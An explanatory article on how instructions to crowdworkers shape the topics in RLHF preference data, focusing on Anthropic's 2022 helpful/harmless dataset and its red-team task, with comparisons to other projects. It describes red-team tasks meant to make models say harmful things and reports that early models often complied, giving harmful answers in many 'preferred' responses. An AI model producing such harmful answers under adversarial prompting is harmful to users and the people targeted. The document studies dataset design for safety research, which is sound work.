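# How instructions to crowdworkers shape the topics in preference data

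## How preference data is collected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people will probably prefer. It uses preference data, which records a prompt (the message a person writes to the model), two or more answers from the model, and which answer a person chose or how they scored them. A single choice between two answers to the same prompt is called a comparison. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives this as a main reason why the method works.

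Many of the people who make comparisons are crowdworkers, whom companies recruit through online labour platforms for short paid tasks. Crowdworkers usually have no question of their own, so they read what the company wants and think of something to type. The elicitation instruction is the text, examples and interface wording that tell them what to write and how to choose. The topic distribution is the share of prompts that falls under each subject. The instruction is one of several things that could shape this distribution.

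Outsiders can see little of this process. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complained that companies neither released nor rigorously tested the models they trained on people's choices, although values enter the system through those models. Public tests of such models have multiplied since 2024, but as of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all its human preference data and explained how it was collected. Much of the evidence on instructions therefore comes from published datasets, several of them years old.

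### From a pick to a trained assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference data. A worker reads the instructions and types a message into a chat window. Two answers appear, and the worker picks one and rates on a scale how strongly they prefer it. They then write a follow-up message and compare two more answers, so a conversation typically yields about four comparisons. Most developers discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer the worker chose.

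The picks go into a reward model, a model that developers train on comparisons to predict which answer people prefer (some papers call it a preference model). It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual recipe borrows from a statistical model of contests, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. The predicted probability of the choice the worker made is

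$$P = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model scores both answers equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A two-point lead for the chosen answer lowers the loss to 0.13, while a two-point lead for the rejected answer raises it to 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the reward model mostly in response to comparisons it gets wrong.

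Training minimises the average of this loss over the whole dataset, and the topic distribution comes in through that average. Sort the comparisons by subject, let $w_t$ be the share of comparisons on subject $t$ and $L_t$ the mean loss on them, and the average becomes

$$\bar{L} = \sum_t w_t L_t .$$

A subject with 40% of the comparisons has 40% of the weight, and a subject that nobody wrote about has none.

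A topic's weight in training can depend on how many comparisons it produces, not just how many prompts. Bai and colleagues weighted every comparison equally, so a topic that led to long conversations counted for more than one that workers dropped after a single exchange. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had people rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that the project averaged the loss within each prompt, partly to keep prompts with many answers from dominating. A published topic distribution can therefore be accurate for prompts but misstate how much each topic counted in training.

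In the last step, developers train the assistant itself. The assistant answers prompts drawn from a dataset, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to raise the average score, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The distribution of topics in these prompts may differ from that in the comparisons. Lambert writes that human-made prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics for the model".

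### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company collects comparisons on two subjects, with 80% on cooking and 20% on personal finance. After the assistant is released, 30% of users' questions are about cooking and 70% are about finance. The reward model picks the answer that people prefer in 75% of cooking comparisons and 60% of finance comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

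The reward model scores 0.80 × 75 + 0.20 × 60 = 72% on data like the company's own, but 0.30 × 75 + 0.70 × 60 = 64.5% on the questions that users ask. A company that tests only on held-back comparisons from its own collection will measure 72% and will not detect the lower score.

The 7.5-point drop is the 50-point shift in topic shares multiplied by the 15-point difference in accuracy, so it would disappear if either were zero. A lopsided topic distribution does not cause this kind of drop in a reward model that is equally accurate on every topic. A list of over-represented topics therefore cannot by itself show that a dataset is bad for training.

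The example holds the two accuracies fixed, but in practice they may depend on the shares. Accuracy on finance might be 60% because the subject is hard, or because it had only a fifth of the weight. The weights matter less if the reward model can fit every subject at once, without trading accuracy on one for accuracy on another. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that their larger reward models were much less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harm data in training. That result covers only two tasks and models with at most 52 billion parameters, and it does not help with a subject that is missing altogether. Scale has not made the data unimportant since then. In 2026, Lambert still named the data as the largest factor in whether the reinforcement learning step succeeds.

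The mix of prompts also affects public rankings of assistants, since a different mix can reorder the models even if no individual vote changes. On the website LMArena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 of these votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

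### Recruitment, writing and choosing

Instructions act at three points: they affect who takes part, what those people write, and what rule they use to choose.

Recruitment can shape the topics in preference data before anyone writes a prompt, because adverts, entry requirements and screening tests determine who takes part, and people bring their interests with them. Bai and colleagues spot-checked workers' writing and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, a test that bears directly on the prompts. The effect of recruitment is easier to isolate in a study with no writing task. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through the labour platform Clickworker and paid them for their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations written for the participants' own purposes. Ways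 of earning money online made up 5.7% of the Indian conversations and 5.9% of the Pakistani ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think it plausible that recruiting among online gig workers inflated these shares, but they had no comparison group from outside the platform, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The elicitation instruction most directly affects what workers write. It may invite any request, list example subjects, forbid repetition, or ask for something narrow. In a red-team task, for example, workers try to get harmful answers out of a model so that developers can study and correct the failures. In commercial projects, the buyer and the data vendor agree on the instructions beforehand, and Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

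The rule for choosing an answer affects later topics, even though the prompt already exists when the worker applies it, because the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer. If one worker must pick the more helpful answer and another the more harmful one, as in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, they will soon be replying to very different things.

Rules about how workers choose between answers can also remove prompts. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), which documents an English and Arabic dataset, reports that 303 of its 2,546 prompts (12%) never reached the preference data because annotators had supplied alternative answers without explicitly marking them as unacceptable, so the makers could not form a pair. Anthropic's project discarded comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference. If close calls are more common in some subjects, a filter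 like this will remove a larger share of the comparisons on those subjects, but neither project published a breakdown that would show whether this happened.

The person who writes a prompt doesn't have to be the one who chooses between the answers. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the same person should do both, since prompt writers may reward a model for agreeing with them. Splitting the work has a drawback in long conversations, where someone must be there to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

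### Where the prompts come from

All of this assumes that workers write the prompts. Often they don't, and then the instructions given to workers explain much less.

Developers can take prompts from user logs, which are stored chatbot conversations. Nobody instructed these users what to ask, although the choice of website and later filtering still affect which requests are included. Developers can also reuse prompts from an older dataset, which reflect instructions that someone else wrote for another purpose. Lambert describes a third option, in which language models generate new prompts from a few seed examples or rewrite existing ones. The seeds then influence the new prompts much as the examples on a task page influence what a crowdworker writes.

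Specialist teams also write prompts. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, curation teams supplied the prompts. Theological and religious issues account for 42.1% of those in the fine-tuning set, followed by political and social issues at 16.1%. This mix reflects the project's purpose rather than what the public asks.

AI models now make some of the comparisons too. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI comparisons perform about as well as human ones, while the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage and do not disclose how much of each kind they use. Having AI compare the responses does not change the distribution of topics unless the prompts also change.

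### Measuring the topic distribution

Researchers have to assign a topic to each prompt, usually by tagging prompts by hand, counting keywords or clustering.

In hand-tagging, people read each prompt and assign it a category from a fixed list. This is slow, and readers disagree. For *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared chatbot conversations, two of the researchers labelled the same 100 messages and reached a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most projects then use a language model to assign labels from the same list. The model used for *ShareChat* matched the final human labels 82% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two datasets may be entirely due to labelling error.

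Such errors may not cancel out. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model sort conversations by manner of use, including a category for people expressing feelings or reflections. In a hand-checked sample, the model found 78% of the conversations that belonged in that category, but only 35% of the conversations it put there were correct, so it counted more than twice as many as the human reader did. Topic labels can be wrong in the same way, although this category describes manner of use rather than topic.

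Keyword counts are easy to run and easy for others to check, but they miss a question about chest pain that uses no medical words, and they can count one text under two topics. Clustering doesn't require a list of topics chosen in advance. A program converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then divides the embeddings into groups, and a person or a model names them. This can reveal topics that nobody thought to list, but the researcher has to decide how many groups there should be, and the groups are not sharply separated. When *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) divided prompts from seven datasets into seven clusters, the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly groups separate, was 0.03.

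Jung and colleagues tried between 100 and 600 clusters on the LMArena prompts and settled on 400, then moved 13% of the clusters by hand because the automatic grouping was not coherent. They reran the procedure with different numbers of clusters to see which prompts fell into the categories where model rankings differed most, or least, from the overall ranking. The runs agreed on 86% of prompts, which is fairly good support for their main finding but weaker support for the exact share of any one subject. The reported distribution also depends on whether the analyst removes duplicates. For example, a question about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" appears 205 times in the data.

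Topic distributions are comparable only if the same method produced them. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, health and wellness accounts for 9.2% of the Brazilian conversations as a single cluster. When the researchers grouped clusters into broad themes by matching keywords in the cluster names, health accounted for 17.3% of the same conversations. OpenAI's fixed list of 24 topics, applied to the data from all four countries, puts 28.8% of conversations under "practical guidance", which can include questions about both symptoms and religious practice. Clustering, by contrast, identified religion as a separate topic in Nigeria and Pakistan.

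Topic counts, even careful ones, miss much of what distinguishes one conversation dataset from another. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained classifiers to tell which dataset a conversation came from, using only the user's side of it. With seven datasets to choose from, the classifier was right 53% of the time, against 14% for guessing. It recognised Anthropic's crowdworker conversations most reliably, at 86%. Suh and Chang then compared three datasets of ordinary users' conversations in pairs, using subsets with the same mix of topics and tasks. Matching the subsets lowered accuracy by only three to four points, from between 79% and 86%.

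## Two instructions in one project: Anthropic's 2022 dataset

For its 2022 dataset, Anthropic gave crowdworkers two tasks in nearly the same chat window. In one, they asked an AI assistant for help and picked the better of two answers. In the other, a red-team task, they tried to make the assistant misbehave and picked the worse answer. Much of the workforce was also the same, so comparing the two sets of conversations gives a rough idea of how much an instruction can change the topics people write about. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not design the tasks as an experiment on wording, and the workers and models differed somewhat between them.

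Researchers usually call the dataset HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". The names of its two parts can mislead, because the harmless part contains the red-team conversations and is therefore full of requests for harmful things.

The data is old, but researchers still use it. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, counted more than 200 models trained on it and carried out what they believe was the first outside audit of any preference dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as a standard benchmark for alignment research. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses it to train a model from the recent Qwen3 family.

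### What Anthropic told the workers

On the helpfulness task, workers could ask for any kind of help that involved only text. Bai and colleagues' examples are answering questions, writing or editing documents, and discussing plans and decisions. A pop-up window showed basic instructions and linked to a longer page.

The published excerpts from that longer page are almost entirely about choosing between answers. Anthropic told workers to ask themselves whether an answer was a thoughtful and honest attempt to help, and never to reward invented facts, websites or statistics. A good assistant, according to the instructions, would behave like a friend or an expert on the subject and would politely refuse anything highly inappropriate. The excerpts offer little guidance on what to write about beyond two sample requests, one about how to introduce a new dog to a cat and one about what a flight from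 Dallas to Atlanta costs.

The red-team task was titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". Its instructions explained that Anthropic had designed the assistant to be helpful, but that the worker's goal was to make it behave badly and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the rest of the task. Workers saw a brief list of example topics. Anthropic asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. It also asked them to write a short description of their plan before they began. Each task had five conversations, typically on five different topics. The instructions also warned workers about upsetting content and encouraged them to choose topics within their tolerance for risk.

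Anthropic did not tell workers what counted as harm. Ganguli and colleagues considered the concept too complex and subjective to define, so they let workers' choices between answers define it. Bai and colleagues likewise mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. When they describe the red-team task in their paper, they mention two kinds of harmful response: help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, and toxic language.

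Partway through the project, Anthropic sent further suggestions over the messaging service Slack to a group of about 30 "select" workers, who regularly received its high-priority tasks. For the helpfulness task, it suggested that they:

- ask for a text in a different style or format;
- paste in a long document, such as a Wikipedia article, and ask for a summary or for specific information;
- ask for a very short answer, or a very thorough one;
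- have the assistant write something in stages;
- ask whether the assistant has a family, and encourage it to admit that it is an AI.

Most of these suggestions are kinds of task and leave the subject open, since a worker can ask for a summary of a text about anything. Another suggestion was to ask for help with things that only seemed bad, such as making an angry, curse-filled email friendly. This moved the helpfulness task closer to the subjects of the harmlessness task, and was meant to help the data separate helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely.

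In the same message, Anthropic widened the notion of harm. It asked workers to find new ways to trick the assistant and suggested nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, to see whether the assistant would correct the mistake. It also suggested that workers ask for important information and treat factual errors as harmful. A select worker who followed this advice could write a red-team prompt about cooking or medicine with nothing offensive or criminal in it. Bai and colleagues did not publish topic counts from before and after the message, so its effect on the data is unknown.

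### How much data each task produced

Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons with three successive kinds of model. The first was a 52-billion-parameter model trained to behave as if it had been prompted with sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The second used rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers, usually 16, and a reward model selects the best to show the worker. Finally, workers talked to models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

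| Model the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Helpfulness comparisons therefore make up about 73% of the dataset, so training on all of it gives everyday subjects nearly three times the weight of harmful ones. People who reuse the data don't always keep that ratio. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses 34,873 helpful and 35,908 harmless training examples, close to an even split. Two models "trained on HH-RLHF" can therefore be trained on quite different mixes of topics, even though nobody wrote new instructions or prompts.

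Anthropic also released the red-team conversations separately, as 38,961 "attacks", each a whole conversation. Ganguli and colleagues collected them from 324 workers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. The two releases overlap because 17,739 of the attacks were on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model, and Anthropic used the comparisons from those attacks to train its harmlessness reward model.

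### What the workers wrote

Chehbouni and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the two parts. Food words such as "oregano" and "squash" stood out in the helpful part, while slurs and words about crime stood out in the harmless part. They then ran topic modelling, a form of clustering that also lists each group's typical words, on each part separately. Topics in the helpful part included cooking, history and holidays, and those in the harmless part included digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. Only one topic appeared in both, and it concerned the interaction itself, with words such as "human", "assistant", "want" and "help".

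Both methods probably exaggerate the gap. The vocabulary comparison ranks words by how much more often they occur in one part than in the other, so it highlights differences and misses what the parts share. The two topic models were built separately and divide their material in different ways, so a reader has to judge from lists of words whether any two topics match. People asking for help may well have written about relationships too, but not often enough, or in similar enough words, to form a topic. Still, these flaws seem unlikely to explain why recipes appear on one side and slurs on the other.

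Some of this difference follows almost by definition from the instructions, since people trying to get harmful answers will write about harmful things. The topics crowdworkers chose within the limits of each instruction are more informative.

Workers on the helpfulness task could choose almost any topic, and they often chose domestic and general-knowledge subjects. The sample requests may have influenced some of these choices. Researchers use the term instruction bias for cases where patterns in the instructions are over-represented in the collected data. If this bias was strong here, topics from the samples, such as pets and air travel, should come up unusually often. Chehbouni and colleagues do not report shares for individual topics, so their results cannot show whether they did.

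The audit also sorted the red-team prompts into ten clusters:

- racist language
- offensive language
- sexual content
- violence
- theft
- drugs
- other illegal activities
- privacy
- harmful pranks
- irrelevant

The last group holds prompts that would not lead a model towards harm, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. The list shows the range of topics but not how common each one is, because the audit does not give the number of prompts in each group.

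Ganguli and colleagues provide a ranking, though from a small sample. They drew 500 attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model and 500 on the RLHF model of the same size. Three reviewers read each conversation and gave it up to two of 20 tags. The five commonest were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
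- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were less common. "Other" was common too, so the 20 tags did not cover everything the workers had thought of.

The most common tags fit the task's wording fairly well. Anthropic asked for "obnoxious" and "offensive" things, and the task's title was about making the assistant *say* bad things. At least three of the top five tags are mainly about offensive or hostile speech. But this match was noticed after the fact, and there is no second wording to compare it with. The brief list of example topics may have had more influence than the adjectives, and Ganguli and colleagues did not compare the collected topics with that list. The audit's groups for theft, drugs and other illegal activities also show that many workers went beyond offensive speech.

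Repetition also affects the ranking. Some workers wrote many requests for insults from one template, changing a word or two each time, a quick way to finish tasks when pay is per task. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so one person's habit could noticeably raise a subject's count.

### What the workers left out

Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues observed no attacks that asked for harmful code. They suggest that sharing the task with more domain experts, or mentioning such attacks in the instructions, might have produced some. They had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, and they say it is unclear how to balance open-ended and specific instructions.

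So the gap could come from the wording or from the workers. An instruction about making an assistant "say" things may not bring programming to mind, and someone who doesn't program is unlikely to think of it anyway. Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise their workers had, but they mention a comparison that gives some support to the second explanation. When experts chosen for particular fields tested the image generator DALL·E 2, they reported problems with copyright and trademarks, a category missing from Anthropic's data. However, DALL·E 2 is a different kind of system, and copyright may be a more obvious worry with pictures.

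Anthropic's own staff also found successful kinds of attack that are absent from the released data, so the crowdworkers' attacks were incomplete. The reason is unclear, because the staff both knew the models well and were not working from the task page.

The safeguards for workers may have reduced the amount of data on some topics. Anthropic required no particular subject and told workers they could avoid anything they found distressing. Many people would choose to avoid writing about child abuse and self-harm, and both were among the less common tags. Workers might have written little about them anyway. But if the safeguards did have this effect, they protected workers while leaving less data on some very serious harms.

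Anthropic filtered privacy requests after collection. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that sought personal information, about 2.4% of the total. Before the public release, they removed text that matched patterns for addresses, phone numbers, identity documents and similar details. The assistant had apparently made up some of this information, but they could not verify all of it. The public version therefore probably understates how often workers asked for personal details.

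### Which groups of people the prompts mention

Chehbouni and colleagues also searched the prompts for 50 identity terms, words that name or describe groups of people. "Old", "young" and "American" were over-represented in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part.

The audit's training data allows a rough estimate of the size of this imbalance. Removing every example whose prompt contained one of the terms cut the training set from 160,800 to 154,076, a drop of 6,724 examples, or 4.2%. Even if all of them had come from the harmless part, they would make up only about 16% of it, and the true figure is lower because some came from the helpful part. Explicit mentions of these groups are thus a minority even among the red-team prompts. A small share can still matter if a term occurs mostly alongside hostile text, and the audit's training experiments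 test whether models learned to associate such terms with harm.

Like other keyword counts, this search is imprecise, because "old" may describe a person, a house or a child's age. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are less ambiguous, and their ranking is consistent with the high ranking of discrimination and hate speech among the tags. Neither the task's title nor its stated goal mentions religion or ethnicity, so many workers apparently thought of insults to groups on their own when asked for something offensive.

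### The answers that workers did not pick

Workers on the red-team task picked the more harmful answer, so the answer they didn't pick is the preferred one for training. It only had to be less harmful than the other answer, so workers didn't necessarily consider it good.

Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of these preferred answers, a random tenth of the harmless part, and sorted them into three categories:

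| Label | What the answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to respond properly, for example with nonsense, a repeated question or a claim not to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Gives what the red-team prompt asked for, or expresses harmful opinions about minority groups | 43.7% |

With a sample this large, chance would move these figures by only a point or two. The labels are less certain. One person read each answer, and when the researchers labelled 400 examples a second time, agreement was moderate (kappa 0.50). The overall shares hardly changed, so they are probably sound even though many individual labels are debatable.

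The three categories also don't cover every conversation. A sensible reply to one of the irrelevant prompts is not a refusal, a failure, or harmful. Depending on how the researchers handled such replies, one of the three shares may be somewhat too high.

In about 43% of the cases, the worker was choosing between a harmful answer and a less harmful one, which the audit calls an "illusion of choice". The rule for choosing made this more likely, since each new turn began from the worse of the two earlier replies. Anthropic adopted the rule so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models, which suited its other research on harm. Bai and colleagues later concluded that the rule had made training harder, and advised others to let conversations move in the better direction.

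The model matters here at least as much as the rule. Nearly all of these answers came from Anthropic's base model of the time, which often failed to understand a request or went along with it. If a model reliably gave two sensible refusals, the data would contain a sensible refusal whichever one the worker picked. The 11.8% figure therefore describes this instruction combined with a model from 2021–22, and is weak evidence of what the same instruction would produce today.

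### Other differences between the two tasks

The contrast in topics might come partly from the workers themselves, because the two tasks went to somewhat different people. The select workers regularly received high-priority tasks, while a larger group from the labour platform Mechanical Turk mainly got red-team tasks. In Anthropic's survey, 39% of the 115 respondents from the larger group were 45 or older, compared with 11% of the 28 select workers who answered. Anthropic also frequently invited workers on the red-team task to switch to the helpfulness task, so those who stayed were presumably more comfortable with unpleasant material.

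These differences are too small to explain the main result. About half of the select workers came from the same pool of American Mechanical Turk workers as the larger group. Without the instruction, the gap would make sense only if one set of people from that pool naturally chatted about recipes and another about crime. Age or background could easily affect smaller contrasts, such as how often alcohol, relationships or a particular ethnic group comes up. Neither Anthropic paper compares what the same workers wrote under each instruction, which would show whether they did.

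A more serious complication is that the two tasks used different mixes of models. About 95% of the red-team comparisons came from the base model, but only 37% of the helpfulness comparisons did. Workers on the helpfulness task later talked to better models, and they may have asked those models more ambitious questions. Bai and colleagues add that workers who had done the task many times may have moved to more esoteric conversations because Anthropic discouraged repetition.

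The model could influence the topic on the red-team task too. Anthropic (2022) reported in a September memo that workers rated their attacks involving misinformation as more successful than those involving digital piracy. Someone who finds a subject that works may return to it in later conversations, and a model with different weaknesses would lead workers to different subjects. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random without telling them which model they had, so workers could not choose a topic to suit a particular model before the conversation began, though they could still learn from experience.

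The audit compared the full parts of the dataset. The base data allows a fairer comparison because both tasks used the same model and contributed similar numbers of comparisons (44,000 and 42,000). Repeating the audit's analysis on only the first message of each conversation in the base data would remove most of the model's influence. It would also help to isolate the effect of the instruction about what to write, because the instruction about which response to choose cannot affect the opening message of a worker's first conversation.

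### Whether Anthropic should have been more specific

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the vague instructions hurt the dataset. Without a definition of harm, workers wrote prompts that ranged from farts and alphabet soup to violent crime. The dataset has no labels for severity, so a silly question counts as much in training as a request for help with a murder. They also object to grouping privacy, social bias, crime and misinformation under one heading, since each may need a different remedy. Other preference datasets do label categories of harm. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that PKU-SafeRLHF marks each prompt and answer against 19 safety categories.

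Bai and colleagues left the instructions so open because they expected varied data to be very valuable. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. Ganguli and colleagues left theirs open to encourage creativity, and because they preferred not to steer workers towards specific sensitive topics that might upset them.

The open instructions were meant to produce varied attacks, but nobody measured whether they did. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that their attacks were more diverse than those in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an earlier collection of about 5,000 conversations, and attributed this at least partly to having more data. The earlier project had also given workers a list of example topics, so comparing the two would not test open instructions against narrow ones. The frequent "other" tag is slightly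 better evidence of variety, because workers found harms that a list of 20 had missed, but the absence of code is evidence against it.

A definition probably would not have made people agree on what is harmful, either. When Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to rate how successful each attack had been, the reviewers' agreement with the original worker was low, with a kappa of 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The auditors had written definitions for their three categories and still reached only 0.50. These figures come from different tasks and slightly different statistics, so they can't be compared closely, but they give no sign that definitions remove most of the disagreement. Judgements of harm can also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings for dangerous prompts with the same meaning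 varied by as much as 100 points depending on the wording.

Some of the odd prompts may have resulted from a specific instruction rather than a vague one. The Slack message told select workers to ask nonsense questions and to count factual errors as harmful. The audit treats the question about alphabet soup as a sign that a worker had a peculiar idea of harm, but that worker may have been following the Slack instruction. The audit does not separate prompts by worker group or date, so the proportion of irrelevant prompts that came from the message is unknown.

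Much of the audit's criticism is about labels, which Anthropic could have added without narrowing what people wrote, as Ganguli and colleagues did for their sample of 1,000 attacks. Tagging every conversation by subject and severity would have cost more, but it would have let developers weight conversations about murder more heavily than those about alphabet soup. Labels can't supply missing subjects such as harmful code, for which Anthropic would have needed different instructions or different workers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with some workers covering a prepared list of harms and others free to find what the list has missed.

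## What other published datasets asked for and received

Developers who want people to write prompts usually either invite them to write about anything or give them a list of subjects or tasks to cover. Several developers have published the wording of their instructions, but counts of the topics people wrote about are rare, so readers often have to infer an instruction's effect from indirect evidence.

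### Open invitations

OpenAI needed prompts for InstructGPT before it had users who wrote the right kind, because customers of its earlier model, GPT-3, rarely typed direct requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three kinds of prompt that the company asked its contractors to write:

- plain prompts, for which contractors made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks were varied;
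- few-shot prompts, which combine an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets and the sentiment of each;
- user-based prompts, which followed the plans that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models.

A separate contractor first turned the applications into vague task descriptions to protect the applicants' privacy. The ideas for user-based prompts therefore came from prospective customers, though contractors wrote the prompts.

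Contractors wrote 89% of the 12,725 prompts for the first training stage, in which the model learned to imitate example answers. That figure is somewhat inflated because OpenAI made several training examples out of each few-shot instruction. Contractors wrote 20% of the 33,207 prompts for the reward model and none of the 31,144 for the reinforcement learning step. Customers wrote the rest, so any effect the contractors' instructions had on the topics was much smaller in the later stages.

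Ouyang and colleagues published a breakdown of the customer prompts by kind of task. Generating text made up 45.6%, open questions 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%, and the rest included chat, rewriting and summarising. These categories give little information about subject matter. The mix also differs from raw demand because OpenAI removed near-duplicates and capped each customer at about 200 prompts. Both steps stopped a few heavy users from dominating the data as they did in Anthropic's red-team task.

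Contractors and customers may have written about different things. Contractors who labelled the prompts found sensitive content in 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts but only 0.9% of the first stage's. If customers wrote all the sensitive prompts, then 8.6% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data were sensitive. The same rate among the few customer prompts in the first stage would make 1.0% of all that stage's prompts sensitive. This is close to the 0.9% that the labellers found, so the contractors probably wrote very little sensitive material when they could write about anything. The estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its labels during the project and not every prompt received every label.

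Google gave crowdworkers three sets of instructions for talking to its chatbot LaMDA, and *LaMDA* (2022) reproduces the wording. In "natural" conversations, workers could raise any topic. In "sensitive" ones, they started with a topic they considered controversial, polarising or uncomfortable. In "adversarial" ones, they tried to provoke an unsafe reply on every turn, and they could consult a long list of what Google counted as unsafe, from hate speech to tax advice. Each session covered one kind of conversation. Google collected about 8,000 conversations, and workers then rated single replies instead of comparing two.

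This came close to an experiment on wording, since people talked to the same chatbot and got many of the same instructions. People in natural conversations could also raise sensitive topics, so a topic count would have shown how often they did so without being asked. *LaMDA* instead reports how raters labeled the chatbot's replies. Of 48,348 replies, they marked 5,570 as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation, and the figures do not separate the three kinds of conversation. Outsiders can't count the topics themselves, because Google told participants that it would not release the data.

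The participants may also have had unusual interests. They were a mix of employees, volunteers and crowdworkers, all in the United States, and 56% of those who answered a survey were between 25 and 34. The people who later rated the replies varied more in age.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, an open dataset for training chatbots. They wrote both the prompts and the assistant's answers, then ranked the answers. The organisers asked for questions that reflected "real-life situations and needs", questions that someone might put to a search engine or a specialist, and requests that called for lateral thinking. They told volunteers not to repeat themselves and not to write anything that an assistant could only refuse. These rules prohibited the overtly harmful requests that filled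 Anthropic's red-team data.

Kilcher and colleagues found 33 topics in the English part of the data, including cooking, music, biology and quantum physics. They published the topics as word clouds, without giving each one's share of the data. Words such as "code", "function", "server" and "training" recur across the clouds, which fits what is known about the volunteers. The project grew out of the open-source machine learning community. In a survey on the project's Discord channel, 89% of the 270 respondents identified as male, and the median age was 26. Recruiting respondents through Discord probably over-represented the most enthusiastic contributors, but they also wrote a large part of the data.

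Kilcher and colleagues expected the dataset to reflect its contributors' interests. As a partial remedy, they suggested narrowing the instructions by giving each person a random Wikipedia page to start from, but they did not test this. It would spread prompts across more subjects, although the subjects in an encyclopedia are not the ones people most need help with.

Recruitment had a more visible effect on the languages. English and Spanish dominate the dataset. The large amount of Spanish was unrelated to the written guidelines, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute it to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community.

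Writing opening prompts was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones volunteers would answer. When they released the data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery. A random draw should leave the mix of topics roughly unchanged, but volunteers also reviewed prompts and rejected unsuitable ones, which could have removed more of some subjects than others.

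### Assigned subjects and tasks

The clearest evidence of an assignment's effect comes from Sparrow, a chatbot that the AI laboratory DeepMind built to answer factual questions. Its researchers wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice" (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They showed each participant one rule and asked them to get the chatbot to break it in conversation.

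To test whether asking participants to target a specific rule worked better than a general request, Sparrow's developers collected 1,078 conversations with its base model. In 538, participants tried to make the model break one specific rule about harm. In the other 540, participants tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, and the instructions listed the specific rules as examples. Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules.

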